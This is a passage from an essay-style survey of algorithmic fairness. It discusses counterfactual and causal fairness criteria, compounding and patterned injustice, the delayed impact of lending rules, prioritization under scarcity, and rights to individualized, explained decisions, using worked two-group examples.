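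Dwork and colleagues therefore wanted the measure to be public and open to revision, with a regulator setting it or a civil rights organization proposing it. They admitted that justifying the assumption that a suitable measure is available is one of the hardest parts of their approach. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of two job applicants with the same experience, one with a bachelor's degree and the other with a master's. It is unclear how far apart the measure should place them. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests asking experts about a small sample of pairs, since a population of 2,000 people contains almost two million. But a sample cannot guarantee that a rule is fair to every pair. The criterion is most useful for making an institution state a judgment that an ordinary threshold leaves implicit.

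### The same person in another group

One can avoid comparing different people by comparing each person with themselves. The US Supreme Court's but-for test, which *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) quotes, is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) turned this idea into a criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A prediction is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. For a person in group a with other recorded features x, every other group a′ and every possible prediction y, they require

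P(Ŷ[A set to a] = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ[A set to a′] = y | x, a).

Ŷ is the prediction and A is the group. Both sides refer to a person who is actually in group a and has features x, and only the imagined group differs.

Nobody can observe the imagined case, so the designer needs a causal model, which consists of a diagram of what affects what and equations for the arrows. One example concerns a car insurer:

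race → taste for red cars ← aggressive driving → accidents

Suppose members of one race like red cars more than other people do, but drive no more aggressively and have no more accidents. Suppose also that a driver's taste for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 1 if they belong to that race. If a driver of that race has a taste of 3, the insurer infers that their aggressiveness, which is hidden, is 2. It then changes the driver's race in the model and recalculates everything that depends on race. Taste falls to 2, while aggressiveness stays at 2. A fair premium must not change, so it can depend on aggressiveness but not on taste alone.

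An insurer that deleted race and used only taste would not keep race from affecting its predictions. If the two races are equally numerous and aggressiveness has a variance of 1, the insurer's best linear prediction multiplies taste by 0.8, so two equally aggressive drivers of different races would get predictions 0.8 apart. To charge them the same, the insurer has to know each driver's race and subtract its effect on taste.

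Kusner and colleagues also used the method to predict the first-year grades of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.873 for a model that used all the data and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex. A fair model based on an estimate of each student's underlying "knowledge" had an error of 0.929. Another, which subtracted the average effects of race and sex from earlier grades and test scores, had an error of 0.918.

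The loss of accuracy is small, but the first model assumes that knowledge does not depend on race or sex. If worse schools leave some students knowing less, the model treats that real difference as bias in their grades and scores. Data cannot fully settle whether the assumption holds, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. Kusner and colleagues concede that even experiments would not make such assumptions testable in general. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that users must also choose which imagined worlds to consider and what makes one close to the actual world.

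### Return of the statistical criteria

Causal criteria are appealing partly because they might avoid the impossibility theorems. Kusner and colleagues argue that the clash between equal opportunity and equal predictive value becomes irrelevant, because a fair tool should not try to predict the recorded outcome if group membership affects it. If prejudiced employers cause some people to lose their jobs and default on loans, even a perfect prediction of default would be counterfactually unfair. The tool should predict only the part of the outcome that group membership did not cause.

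However, the tool then no longer estimates what will actually happen. In the two-group example, if group membership caused the whole difference in base rates, fair scores might average 0.4 in both groups. They would understate the risk in A and overstate it in B, so calibration within groups would fail.

Kusner and colleagues prove that counterfactual fairness implies statistical parity if the hidden causes can be worked out exactly from the recorded data and do not themselves depend on the group, as in the insurance example. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) makes the broader claim in its title, using another name for statistical parity. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) match counterfactual fairness to different statistical criteria depending on how the data arose. Under their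 assumptions, it coincides with statistical parity when group membership distorts the measured features but does not affect the outcome. It coincides with equalized odds when people's outcomes determined who entered the data, and with calibration when their other features did. An auditor can therefore sometimes use a statistical test to check a causal claim, but must first decide which causal account of the data is true.

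*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes a test of the model's workings. An auditor calculates how much each variable contributed to each prediction, then trains a second model to guess people's groups from these contributions. If the guesses beat chance, Ferrara concludes that the first model treats the groups differently. The test can expose a model that favors a group on one variable and penalizes it on another, so that the final rates look equal. But the contributions add up to the prediction, so the test is at least as strict as statistical parity. In the two-group example, guessing A for everyone with a flag and B for everyone else is already right for 1,400 of the 2,000 people.

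### Permitted and forbidden paths

Counterfactual fairness forbids every influence of group membership, including influences that many people find acceptable. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 percent of the men who applied for graduate study and 35 percent of the women. Within departments, women did about as well as men or slightly better, but they more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Sex could affect admission in two ways:

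sex → choice of department → admission

sex → admission

Kusner and colleagues judge the first path acceptable if the applicant controls the choice. They therefore allow a version of their criterion that changes a person's group only along the forbidden paths.

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) give a less obvious case in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. In their diagram of college admissions, race affects educational opportunities, which affect test scores in two ways:

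race → opportunities → preparation for college → test score → decision

race → opportunities → test score → decision

A committee might permit the first path, because preparation matters for college, and forbid the second, which could reflect access to test coaching. To check a decision, it would recalculate the applicant's test score using the other group's opportunities but the applicant's actual preparation. Choosing which paths to permit is a moral judgment, as is choosing a similarity measure. Someone who thinks unequal schools are the main injustice would forbid the first path too.

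### A college that admits by lottery

Nilforoshan and colleagues then examined how these criteria would affect a college that wants both graduates and a diverse class. They simulated 100,000 applicants from two race groups, one of which had fewer opportunities on average. For each of several causal criteria, they found the best admissions policy that met it. In every case, another policy produced both more graduates and a more diverse class. They proved that this holds for most of the criteria under almost every distribution of the data, and for the remaining one in some common cases.

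Counterfactual fairness and the version that forbids only the coaching path did especially badly in their example, because both required the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their test score. Suppose the applicants with the best chance of admission have a 60 percent chance. Had their race been different, each of them might have had any of the possible test scores. Fairness requires their average chance across those scores to be 60 percent too, and since no score gives a higher chance, every score must give 60 percent. The same argument then applies to everyone else. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and age had no causal connection with race, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

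The argument fails if changing race would move everyone's test score by the same number of points, because the college could then set thresholds that differ by that amount. The insurance example works because race adds exactly 1 to everyone's taste for red cars. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare in practice, which seems right for anything as complicated as schooling.

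Their claim that everyone would prefer another policy covers only people who agree on how to rank applicants within each race and who value diversity to differing degrees, including not at all. It leaves out anyone who thinks race should not affect a decision whatever the results. Such a person would object to the better policies, which generally use a separate threshold for each race. The result is therefore a strong argument against using causal criteria to help a disadvantaged group, but a weak argument against valuing blindness for its own sake.

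### Whether race or sex can change on its own

All the causal criteria assume that one can change a person's group in a model and leave everything that does not depend on it unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) deny this in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* They argue against modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal diagram stands for a separate mechanism that one can alter without altering the others.

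Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex, as a social category, is like religion. A causal diagram might show being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and believing in the resurrection, but these are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. If the arrows were separate mechanisms, all Catholics could attend synagogue on Saturdays instead and "Catholic" would still mean the same thing. Similarly, they say, mathematics is "a male-y thing" in our society, and the patterns that make it so are part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman.

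They support this with a comparison to attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps cruel, but not wrong in the way sex discrimination is. That would change if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as unsuited to it. If such patterns make sex discrimination a special wrong, a diagram that separates sex from its "effects" removes what matters. We may then learn little about whether Berkeley treated women fairly by asking how it would have treated them in a world where they applied to mathematics as often as men.

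The argument does not show that every decision based on a mathematics degree is sex discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that we also need a moral theory of which decisions are wrong, and they want researchers to diagram what makes up a social group before debating fairness. Kohler-Hausmann had already argued in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that the problem with treating race as a cause is not the practical difficulty of changing it. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* allows that experiments can test for discrimination if researchers defend theories of what race is and what just treatment is.

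Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. Weinberger (2023) gives a fuller answer in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, which replies to earlier work by Kohler-Hausmann and others. He starts from an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, in which putting stereotypically Black or white names on similar résumés affected how many applicants got a call back. The experiment changed a signal of race rather than anyone's race, and the result counts as evidence of racial discrimination because employers take the name as information about race. Researchers now run similar tests on language models.

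Weinberger argues that race can be a social construct without being reducible to the signals by which people recognize it. He therefore also rejects the proposal to replace race with the employer's perception of race. Earlier discrimination may have kept an applicant from gaining qualifications, and the current employer's perception cannot explain that.

This is a good defense of the résumé experiment, but it supports counterfactual fairness less well. Weinberger points out that a candidate who was turned down for a job last week is presumably not asking whether she would have got it if she had lived her whole life as a member of another race. Testing for counterfactual fairness means answering a question close to that one, because the test includes the effects of race on schooling, income and everything else in the file. He also limits his argument to cases in which people or institutions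 detect someone's race, and says that redlining and wider patterns of discrimination are harder. A tool that learns from ZIP codes and is never given names belongs with these harder cases.

### Comparing matched people

Fabian Beigang's proposal also separates group membership from the traits that usually accompany it, but it keeps the statistical criteria. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would pair people from the two groups who are alike in everything except the protected characteristic, then check predictive values and error rates only among those pairs.

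In the two-group example, suppose everyone with the same score has the same file. An auditor can then pair people across the two groups, matching 200 from each who score 0.7 and 400 from each who score 0.2.

| | Matched members of A | Matched members of B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, outcome occurs | 140 | 140 |
| Flagged, outcome does not occur | 60 | 60 |
| Not flagged, outcome occurs | 80 | 80 |
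| Not flagged, outcome does not occur | 320 | 320 |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| False negative rate | 36.4% | 36.4% |

Both criteria now hold, because matching has made the base rates equal. This confirms that the tool treats people with the same file alike. But the comparison leaves out 400 flagged members of A who have no match in B. They include 120 of the 180 members of A with the original complaint, those whom the tool wrongly flags.

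What counts as a match is also open to dispute. Suppose a bank refuses a Black applicant and approves a white one with a higher income. If income is only a fact about their finances, the two are not a match, and the different decisions don't show unfairness. But if lower income is partly what it means to be Black in an unequal society, as social constructionists about race may hold, then comparing only applicants with equal incomes removes part of the difference the comparison was supposed to test.

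## The view that decisions must not deepen existing injustice

Suppose a lender's records are accurate, and members of group A in the two-group example miss payments more often than members of B because they earn less as a result of discrimination by employers. A score that tracks this difference can be calibrated, and the lender can treat identical files identically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a real case. The average Black person in the United States has less wealth and income than the average white person, so an algorithm may score Black applicants lower on average without data on their race. If past discrimination caused the difference, refusing the loans may add to the harm. Writers who find this unfair disagree about why, and therefore about what the lender should do instead.

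### Adding to an earlier wrong

Amy's partner abused her. Abused women are more likely than other women to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that prices by risk charges Amy more. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) argues that the insurer compounds the injustice, because it takes the abuse as its reason for making Amy still worse off. This holds even though the insurer did not abuse her and its estimate is correct. Hellman thinks this is a moral reason against the higher price, though other reasons can outweigh it.

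An actor can also compound an injustice by acting on its effects. Aliyah lacks skills because her school received less than its fair share of funding, and an employer rejects her for lacking them. Hellman holds the employer partly responsible for deepening the injustice because it chooses its own hiring criteria and cannot ignore that schools are unequal. Her earlier *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2017) traces the idea to a 1969 case in which a federal appeals court barred a seniority system that kept Black workers out of a company's better-paid jobs.

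Correcting inaccurate records would not help Amy or Aliyah, and collecting more data might not either. In another of Hellman's examples, employers discriminate against Darnell, so he earns less. A lender that worries about relying on income turns to machine learning and uses credit history, health and marital status instead. But low pay can damage a credit history, discrimination can damage health, and men with low salaries are less likely to marry. The new variables may therefore carry the same injustice into the lender's decision.

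Hellman accepts that her principle may make a difference only for applicants who just miss the cutoff. In the two-group example, nobody scores between 0.2 and 0.7, so a lender that gave the principle modest weight would approve the same people as before. Competition also limits the principle, because an insurer that charged abuse victims the ordinary price and spread the cost over its other customers might lose those customers to rivals. Hellman therefore thinks a law binding all insurers may be necessary, and many American states have one.

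It is also uncertain whether the principle covers only earlier injustice or misfortune as well. Hellman imagines Brett, whose father and brother are in prison, and a parole board that counts this against him because family criminality predicts reoffending. She is open to the idea that people should also avoid compounding misfortune, but is more confident about injustice. If misfortune counts, the principle protects anyone with bad luck and no longer explains why race and sex deserve special attention.

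### Inequality that follows group lines

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, gives race and sex special importance without relying on history. His concern is patterned inequality, in which members of a socially recognizable group are disproportionately among the worse off. He argues that this pattern does harm that equally large but unpatterned inequality would not, and that the harm would be just as bad if the pattern had arisen innocently. When employers expect less of a group, they hire fewer of its members. People in the group then have less reason to acquire skills, which confirms the expectation. Segregation concentrates the damage, because people depend on neighbors and relatives for contacts and money. Stigma makes outsiders less sympathetic to the group.

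Eidelson's objection would apply even to a lender that knew exactly who would repay. In the two-group example, that lender would approve 500 members of A and 700 members of B, giving more opportunities to the group that already had more. Imperfect prediction makes this worse because, as Grant describes, disadvantaged people lack evidence in their favor. Members of A make up 42 percent of the people who would repay, but only 33 percent of those the tool scores at 0.2.

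On this account, a member of A has a claim to help because helping them improves the pattern, not because the lender would otherwise wrong them. Eidelson accepts that people who are just as badly off may get no such help. He and Hellman disagree most clearly here. If a poor member of B also went to an unjustly funded school, the lender has a reason to take that into account under Hellman's principle but not under Eidelson's.

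### Whose interests the criteria protect

In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) makes a similar complaint about the fairness criteria themselves. He imagines a company that promotes the employees it expects to add most to profits. Its algorithm passes over several Black employees because it predicts that they are more likely to have children or to care for elderly relatives. An economist finds no discrimination, because the algorithm maximizes profits as intended. In a second example, a university sets different cutoffs for different groups to admit more minority students, and an auditor finds the system biased. Kasy, himself an economist, thinks both verdicts come from defining bias as a departure from the decision-maker's goal.

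In Kasy's model, an employer wants to hire everyone whose contribution to profits, M, exceeds the wage. Most fairness criteria allow unequal hiring if differences in M can justify it. Kasy proved that when M has only two possible values, the groups' error rates and predictive values must become nearly equal as the employer's profits approach what it would earn if it knew everyone's M. An employer can therefore pass these tests by predicting well, however few members of one group it hires.

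This supports a weaker criticism than Kasy's. No real employer knows everyone's M, and an employer that makes the most profitable use of imperfect data can still have very unequal error rates across groups. Equalizing them may cost the employer money, as it did for the lender in Hardt and colleagues' study. In such cases, equalized odds does more than protect the decision-maker's interests. But Kasy is right that a perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, whatever happens to the people refused.

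He proposes judging an algorithm by its effect on welfare. An analyst would estimate how well off people with given features would be with and without the loan or job, then average the results, giving more weight to gains for people who are worse off. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, for example, a $10,000 raise adds about 2.7 times as much welfare for someone earning $30,000 as for someone earning $90,000. This method requires information about people's lives that auditors who compare scores with outcomes do not collect. Someone must also decide whose welfare counts and how to measure it.

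### Changing what the decision does

A court with perfect foresight would jail 500 members of A and 300 members of B. It would make no mistakes, and its decisions would satisfy both calibration and equalized odds. Green (2021) argues in *Impossibility of What?* that using even a perfectly accurate risk tool would still punish Black communities for conditions that discrimination created, such as segregation and underfunded schools. He uses the term "formal" for an approach that looks only at the decision itself. Under his alternative, substantive algorithmic fairness, analysts first ask whether the disparities reflect a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. They then look for reforms, and only after that ask whether an algorithm could help with them.

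Green distinguishes two kinds of reform. A relational response reduces the inequality that feeds into the decision, so that race and risk are less closely linked. A structural response reduces the harm the decision does to people judged unfavorably, for instance by limiting detention before trial. He models his approach on the work of the legal scholar Martha Minow. An employer that refuses maternity leave treats women and men alike but leaves women at a disadvantage, while one that grants it marks women out as different. Collectively financed parental leave for everyone avoids both problems.

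Green says such reforms offer an escape from the impossibility theorems. The reforms can make the conflict matter less, since a false positive does less damage if it leads to a text-message reminder than if it leads to jail. But the theorems still apply to the decisions that remain. A plan to reduce segregation also gives little guidance to a judge who must rule now under existing law. Green would still use the formal methods where neither kind of injustice is present.

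### The case for equal shares

None of these four writers simply asks for statistical parity. *The (Im)possibility of Fairness*, by the computer scientists Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, explains what would justify it. The paper distinguishes the quality on which a decision should depend, such as a student's potential, from what an institution can observe, such as a test score. Someone who assumes that the observations faithfully reflect the quality has reason to treat people with similar scores similarly. Someone who assumes that the groups do not differ in the quality will attribute any difference in their scores to distortion, and has reason to select an equal share of each group. Nobody can tell from the scores which assumption is right, because the quality is unobserved.

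Whether the groups in the lending example differ depends on which quality matters. They differ in how likely people are to repay the loan, but they may not differ in how reliably people would manage money on a given income. A lender that assumed equal reliability and lent accordingly would still have to collect repayments from people with unequal incomes.

Parity is a better criterion when a benefit does not depend on a prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an advertisement for careers in science and engineering that was meant to be gender-neutral but reached more men than women. Lambrecht and Tucker, who studied the advertisement, suggested that other advertisers had bid more for women's attention. Showing it to equal shares of women and men would not leave anyone with a debt they could not repay or a job they could not do.

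The standard objection to parity in lending is that it rules out even perfect prediction, since the omniscient lender approves 50 percent of A and 70 percent of B. To equalize the shares, the lender would have to approve 200 more members of A, all of whom would default, or refuse 200 members of B who would repay. This objection is strong for someone who thinks fairness requires only accurate prediction, but weaker against Eidelson and Green, who deny that perfect prediction would make the decision fair. They would also need to know whether the 200 extra loans helped anyone.

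Equal shares may also fall short of what this view requires. Kasy points out that a group can get the same share of jobs as another and remain worse off because it started with less. Parity also does not address inequality within a group, so a lender could satisfy it by approving only A's richest members.

### Loans that leave people worse off

Liu, Dean and colleagues gave an early formal answer to the question of who benefits in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). In their model, a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. With the values they used for American credit scores, repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150. A borrower who repays with probability r can then expect a change of

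75r − 150(1 − r) = 225r − 150,

which is positive only if r is above two thirds. In the two-group example, a loan adds 30 points on average for people with a default risk of 0.2 and subtracts 82.5 for people with a risk of 0.7. The table compares three lending rules.

| | Loans in A | Loans in B | Average change in A | Average change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 400 | 800 | +12 | +24 |
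| Parity, by lending more to A | 800 | 800 | −21 | +24 |
| Parity, by lending less to B | 400 | 400 | +12 | +12 |

With one threshold, both groups gain but the gap between them grows by 12 points, as Eidelson would expect. Lending more to A makes A worse off on average and widens the gap by 45 points. Lending less to B stops the gap from growing, but only by denying loans to people who would have benefited. Equal opportunity would do even more damage than parity if the lender achieved it by lending more to A. It would require 457 extra loans to A, and A's average score would fall by about 26 points.

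Liu and colleagues proved that either criterion can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. In their model, a lender that pursues only profit never lowers the average, provided that the lender's loss from a default, relative to its gain from repayment, is at least as large as the borrower's. They found that fairness criteria do better when the lender underestimates how often a disadvantaged group repays, since some of the extra loans then go to people likely to repay.

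The model covers only one round of lending. D'Amour and colleagues simulated repeated decisions in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020) and showed that analyzing a single step can miss important long-term effects. In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020), Zhang and colleagues worked out where such a process settles and found that the same fairness constraint can reduce inequality or increase it. The result depends partly on whether being accepted helps people qualify next time or weakens their incentive to do so. Predicting whether a criterion will help a disadvantaged group therefore requires evidence about the particular setting.

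This is a stronger objection to parity as a general rule than to the concern with injustice. Eidelson gives a similar example, in which a bank relaxes its mortgage rules and many of the new borrowers lose their homes. He says his view favors the stricter rules if that outcome sets back the effort to reduce patterned inequality. Kasy's approach would also count the harm. Hellman's principle seems to permit refusing a loan that would probably hurt the applicant, since the refusal would not make them worse off.

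Green's approach would question the penalty for default. If a reform cut it from 150 points to 25, a borrower with a risk of 0.7 could expect to gain 5 points instead of losing 82.5. The extra loans would then help A on average, with the same scores and the same borrowers. (The lender would still lose money on them unless someone else covered the losses.)

### When there is not enough to go around

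So far the lender has had enough money for everyone it wanted to approve. Public agencies often have too little. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) compare how two ways of allocating resources work as those resources shrink. Under strict ranking, an agency serves everyone in the top category before moving to the next, and draws lots in the category where resources run out. Under weighting, each category gets a fixed share of whatever is available.

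Suppose a public loan fund discovers that 100 of the 1,200 people with a risk score of 0.2 have a risk of only 0.1, and that 98 of those 100 are in group B and 2 are in group A. The fund lends to these 100 first and then draws lots among the other 1,100.

| Loans available | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 40% | 80% | 40 | 2 |
| 600 | 18.3% | 41.7% | 23.4 | 2.3 |
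| 150 | 2.0% | 13.0% | 11.0 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 9.8% | 9.6 | 49 |
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.98% | 0.96 | 49 |

As loans become scarce, the gap shrinks to less than one point, while a member of B becomes 49 times as likely as a member of A to get a loan. Moon and Guha conclude that under strict ranking, the relative disparity can become arbitrarily large. This requires a group to be rare or absent at the top of the ranking. Once the fund lends only to the top category, further cuts don't change the ratio, as the last two rows show. But if all 100 people in that category belonged to B, the ratio would be 277 with 101 loans and would have no finite value with 100 or fewer.

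Weighting prevents this. If the fund gave 30 percent of its loans to the top category and 70 percent to the other, the ratio would be about 2.9 whether it had 100 loans to give or 10. About 18 of every 100 loans would default, instead of 10.

In their own, less dramatic example, Moon and Guha used October 2024 data on people in shelters in a large North American city and assumed that families are housed before single adults. If there were housing for 5 percent of the shelter population, 5.5 percent of refugees and 4.4 percent of other people would get it. The gap is about one percentage point, but refugees' chance is 26 percent higher (calculated from unrounded figures). If 70 percent of the housing went to families and 30 percent to single adults, refugees' chance would be 13 percent higher. Moon and Guha suggest that officials may find the small gap acceptable while people waiting for housing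 notice the ratio between the two groups' chances.

Kasy's approach should give more weight to the gap, because it depends on how many people gain and how much, and ten small loans change little in either group. Eidelson has reason to consider both the gap and the ratio. Ten loans hardly affect who is rich and who is poor, but if they were ten judgeships and nearly all went to B, the result could reinforce stereotypes about who belongs in high office. Only the ratio would show that imbalance. Hellman's principle needs neither measure, since it depends on why the fund refused each person, not how many others in the group it refused. For Green, a ratio of 49 would be a reason to ask why there are so few loans and why A has so few people in the top category.

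### Repairing the injustice elsewhere

Hedden's reply to all of these views is that we should keep the fair prediction and repair the injustice elsewhere, as he illustrates with the rush-hour charge. A government could pay benefits to people whom discrimination has made poorer, or fund services that help them repay loans. These measures would also reach people who never apply for a loan.

A lender can also change its threshold without changing its predictions. Kleinberg and three economists argued in a 2018 paper, quoted by Eidelson, that someone who cares about the makeup of the selected group "should not change the choice of estimator" but should change how they use the estimate, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups. The delayed-impact example supports this. A lender that reported a risk of 0.4 for members of A whose real risk was 0.7 would no longer know which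 borrowers a loan was likely to hurt, or which needed a smaller loan or more time to pay. However, Green notes that setting different thresholds for different races would be illegal in many settings.

The reply is convincing about predictions, and all four writers can accept that much, since each objects mainly to what people do with accurate information. It is less convincing as a reason for the lender to do nothing. Governments often fail to provide the remedy, and Hellman's principle is meant for people who must deal with a victim of injustice in the meantime. Money also cannot easily repair some harms. If employers rarely hire members of A, a tax credit may raise the incomes of people in that group, but it will not give them colleagues who can recommend them for the next job, or give employers experience that contradicts a stereotype. On Eidelson's account, changing who gets the jobs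 is itself part of the remedy, so the case for providing the remedy outside the decision is weaker for hiring than for a loan that the borrower probably cannot repay.

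## The view that each person is owed a sound and answerable decision

Suppose a developer retrains the tool in the two-group example. The new version clears 50 of the 180 harmless members of A whom the old one flagged, and flags 50 of the 320 whom the old one did not. The counts and error rates in the table stay the same, but 50 people now go to jail in place of 50 others. Both versions therefore score the same on any statistical criterion that uses only these counts. The 50 people newly in jail can still ask what justifies putting them there. Their complaint is non-comparative in Feinberg's sense, because it does not depend on how others fare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, American constitutional law mostly handles such complaints under due process and comparative ones under equal protection. Some writers would call non-comparative complaints matters of justice rather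 than fairness.

### Judged by what other people did

A score of 0.7 reflects how often an outcome occurred among other people with similar files. In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, Jorgensen (2021) asks whether judging someone by such a score is alone enough to violate the right to be "treated as an individual," which judges and legal theorists have invoked against statistical evidence. Cleaner data would not remove the objection, because every tool of this kind bases its scores on other people's conduct.

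It is hard to say what the right protects. Jorgensen concludes that the procedures of criminal law must be justifiable to each person subject to them, and not only on average. A lower crime rate does not justify extra suspicion of someone who did nothing to attract it, unless that person gains enough in return. The right can't simply be a right to a more personal decision, because a tool with many variables can tailor a sentence more closely than broad sentencing categories do. A presumption that each citizen obeys the law explains more, but it lapses after conviction, when courts also use scores.

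She therefore sets three conditions on any factor used to predict crime. People must be able to control it, and they must be able to find out that it counts. If using it imposes burdens that people cannot avoid, the benefits to those people must outweigh the burdens. The COMPAS question about whether a parent ever went to jail fails the first condition. So do parental neglect and experiences of domestic violence, which *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* (Dancy, 2026) lists among the factors that can raise a reoffending score. Buying large amounts of ammonium nitrate fertilizer might pass. Jorgensen thinks the conditions rule out the most common uses of prediction in bail and street crime but may allow prediction to be used against white-collar crime.

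Officials sometimes want to keep the factors secret so that people cannot game them. Jorgensen answers that gaming is a problem only when people can easily change a factor without changing the conduct it stands for. Studying for the law school admission test, for example, also improves the reasoning that law schools want. If a factor has so little to do with crime that criminals can easily shed it, the state has a poor case for secretly holding it against innocent people.

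A common reply is that people generalize too. A judge who raises bail because a defendant has missed three court dates is relying on how such defendants usually behave. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that humans and learning algorithms both depend on induction, so neither can avoid bias. This is a good argument against banning generalization, but Jorgensen does not want to ban it. Her principle also applies to judges, and she thinks cash bail violates it because the worst burdens of cash bail fall on the poor. People who stay in jail because they cannot post bond have a median income of about $15,000 a year.

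Age is a harder problem for her because it is one of the most useful predictors of re-arrest and nobody controls it. A court that ignored age might jail a 60-year-old man because of what 20-year-olds with the same record did, just as a court that ignores sex may jail low-risk women. The control condition would then spare younger men a generalization based on age, but older men would be subject to a cruder one that ignores age.

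Sabera's *Beyond “Fairness”* builds on Jorgensen's work to reject predictive punishment altogether. The argument relies on negative retributivism, the theory that courts may punish only the guilty and never more than they deserve. Under this theory, a forecast of future crimes cannot justify a longer sentence. The argument applies directly to sentences like Paul Zilly's, but less to bail, which is not supposed to be a punishment.

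### Predictions too weak for the stakes

A person might accept statistical prediction in principle and still object that this tool is not accurate enough to justify jailing anyone. COMPAS was correct for 65 percent of the 7,214 defendants in Broward County, while a rule that flagged nobody would have been correct for 55 percent. Jorgensen reports that the accuracy of predicting social outcomes such as arrests has leveled off at about 65 to 70 percent, roughly what much simpler tools achieved in the 1970s. She cites research by Dressel and Farid in which a formula using seven facts about each defendant did about as well as COMPAS, and so did untrained people shown the same facts.

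The bail formula already partly accounts for weak tools, because a poor predictor gives few people a score above a demanding threshold. Jorgensen adds a second requirement, which she calls resilience. Before seriously harming someone, an official needs a belief that further information is unlikely to overturn. Suppose two defendants both score 0.7, but one has a thick file and the other an almost empty one. A single interview might lower the second estimate to 0.2. Both scores can be calibrated, and a threshold would treat the defendants alike, but the court has more reason to investigate further before jailing the second.

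### Reasons that people can use

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a complex, proprietary model for rating teachers, and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. Teachers could not find anyone to explain the results. One of them, Sarah Bax, asked how the city could justify using "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation." Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that when people cannot avoid an institution that has power over them, it owes them explanations.

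Her argument rests on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan their conduct around them and challenge mistakes. Kyle Behm could do little of this when he applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red," the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and Vredenburgh points out that they could not tell from the score alone whether anyone had wronged them. They would also need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job.

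She therefore asks for two kinds of explanation. A causal explanation shows people how to get a better result, such as which debts to pay down first. A normative one gives the rule and the reasons for it, so that people can dispute them. Neither requires an account of what an official was thinking.

A simple explanation of a decision may leave out what matters, a complete one may be useless to anyone but an expert, and writing a separate one for each person would be very expensive. To address these problems, Vredenburgh proposes that institutions describe their rules in general terms and provide free experts to help people use them. Her best example is an Australian system that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every two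 weeks, including the weeks when they rightly claimed benefits. A seasonal worker can spot that error from the general rule, without seeing the code.

This works less well for a complex model, whose developers may only be able to offer a simpler model that imitates it. The imitation can be right about most people but wrong about the person asking. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people have reason to want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, contend that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. These objections apply more strongly to explaining a complex model's result in one case than to publishing a rule. An institution can also avoid the problem by using a simpler model to make its decisions, which seems to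 reduce accuracy only slightly when predicting arrests.

In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Behrends, Basl and Grant argue that people who decide about others have duties of consideration, which concern both how they weigh evidence and how they act on it, and that automated systems sometimes lead them to violate these duties. An official who cannot see how a system reached its result may not know whether it ignored important evidence or used evidence that should not count. A published rule and an appeal might satisfy Vredenburgh, but the official would still not know how the system had used the evidence.

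Defenders of opaque tools reply that human minds are opaque too. Judge Hurley, for example, could not recall whether Brisha Borden's score had influenced him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a continuing dispute over whether to demand better explanations from AI than from people. But banks and welfare offices rarely leave an important decision to one person's unexplained judgment. They use written rules, records and appeals, partly because people are inconsistent and explain themselves badly. An opaque tool that bypasses those safeguards is worse than a person whose reasoning is opaque but who works within them.

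### Whether a human must decide

Someone might object to a decision because no person made it, even if it is fully explained. The philosopher Linda Eggert argues that machines lack "moral receptiveness," the ability to appreciate what is morally at stake. On her account, this includes reasoning about conflicts between values and caring about getting the answer right. She writes mainly about weapons and vehicles, but suggests that people's interest in a receptive human judge might be decisive in criminal sentencing, though it would not matter for sorting recycling.

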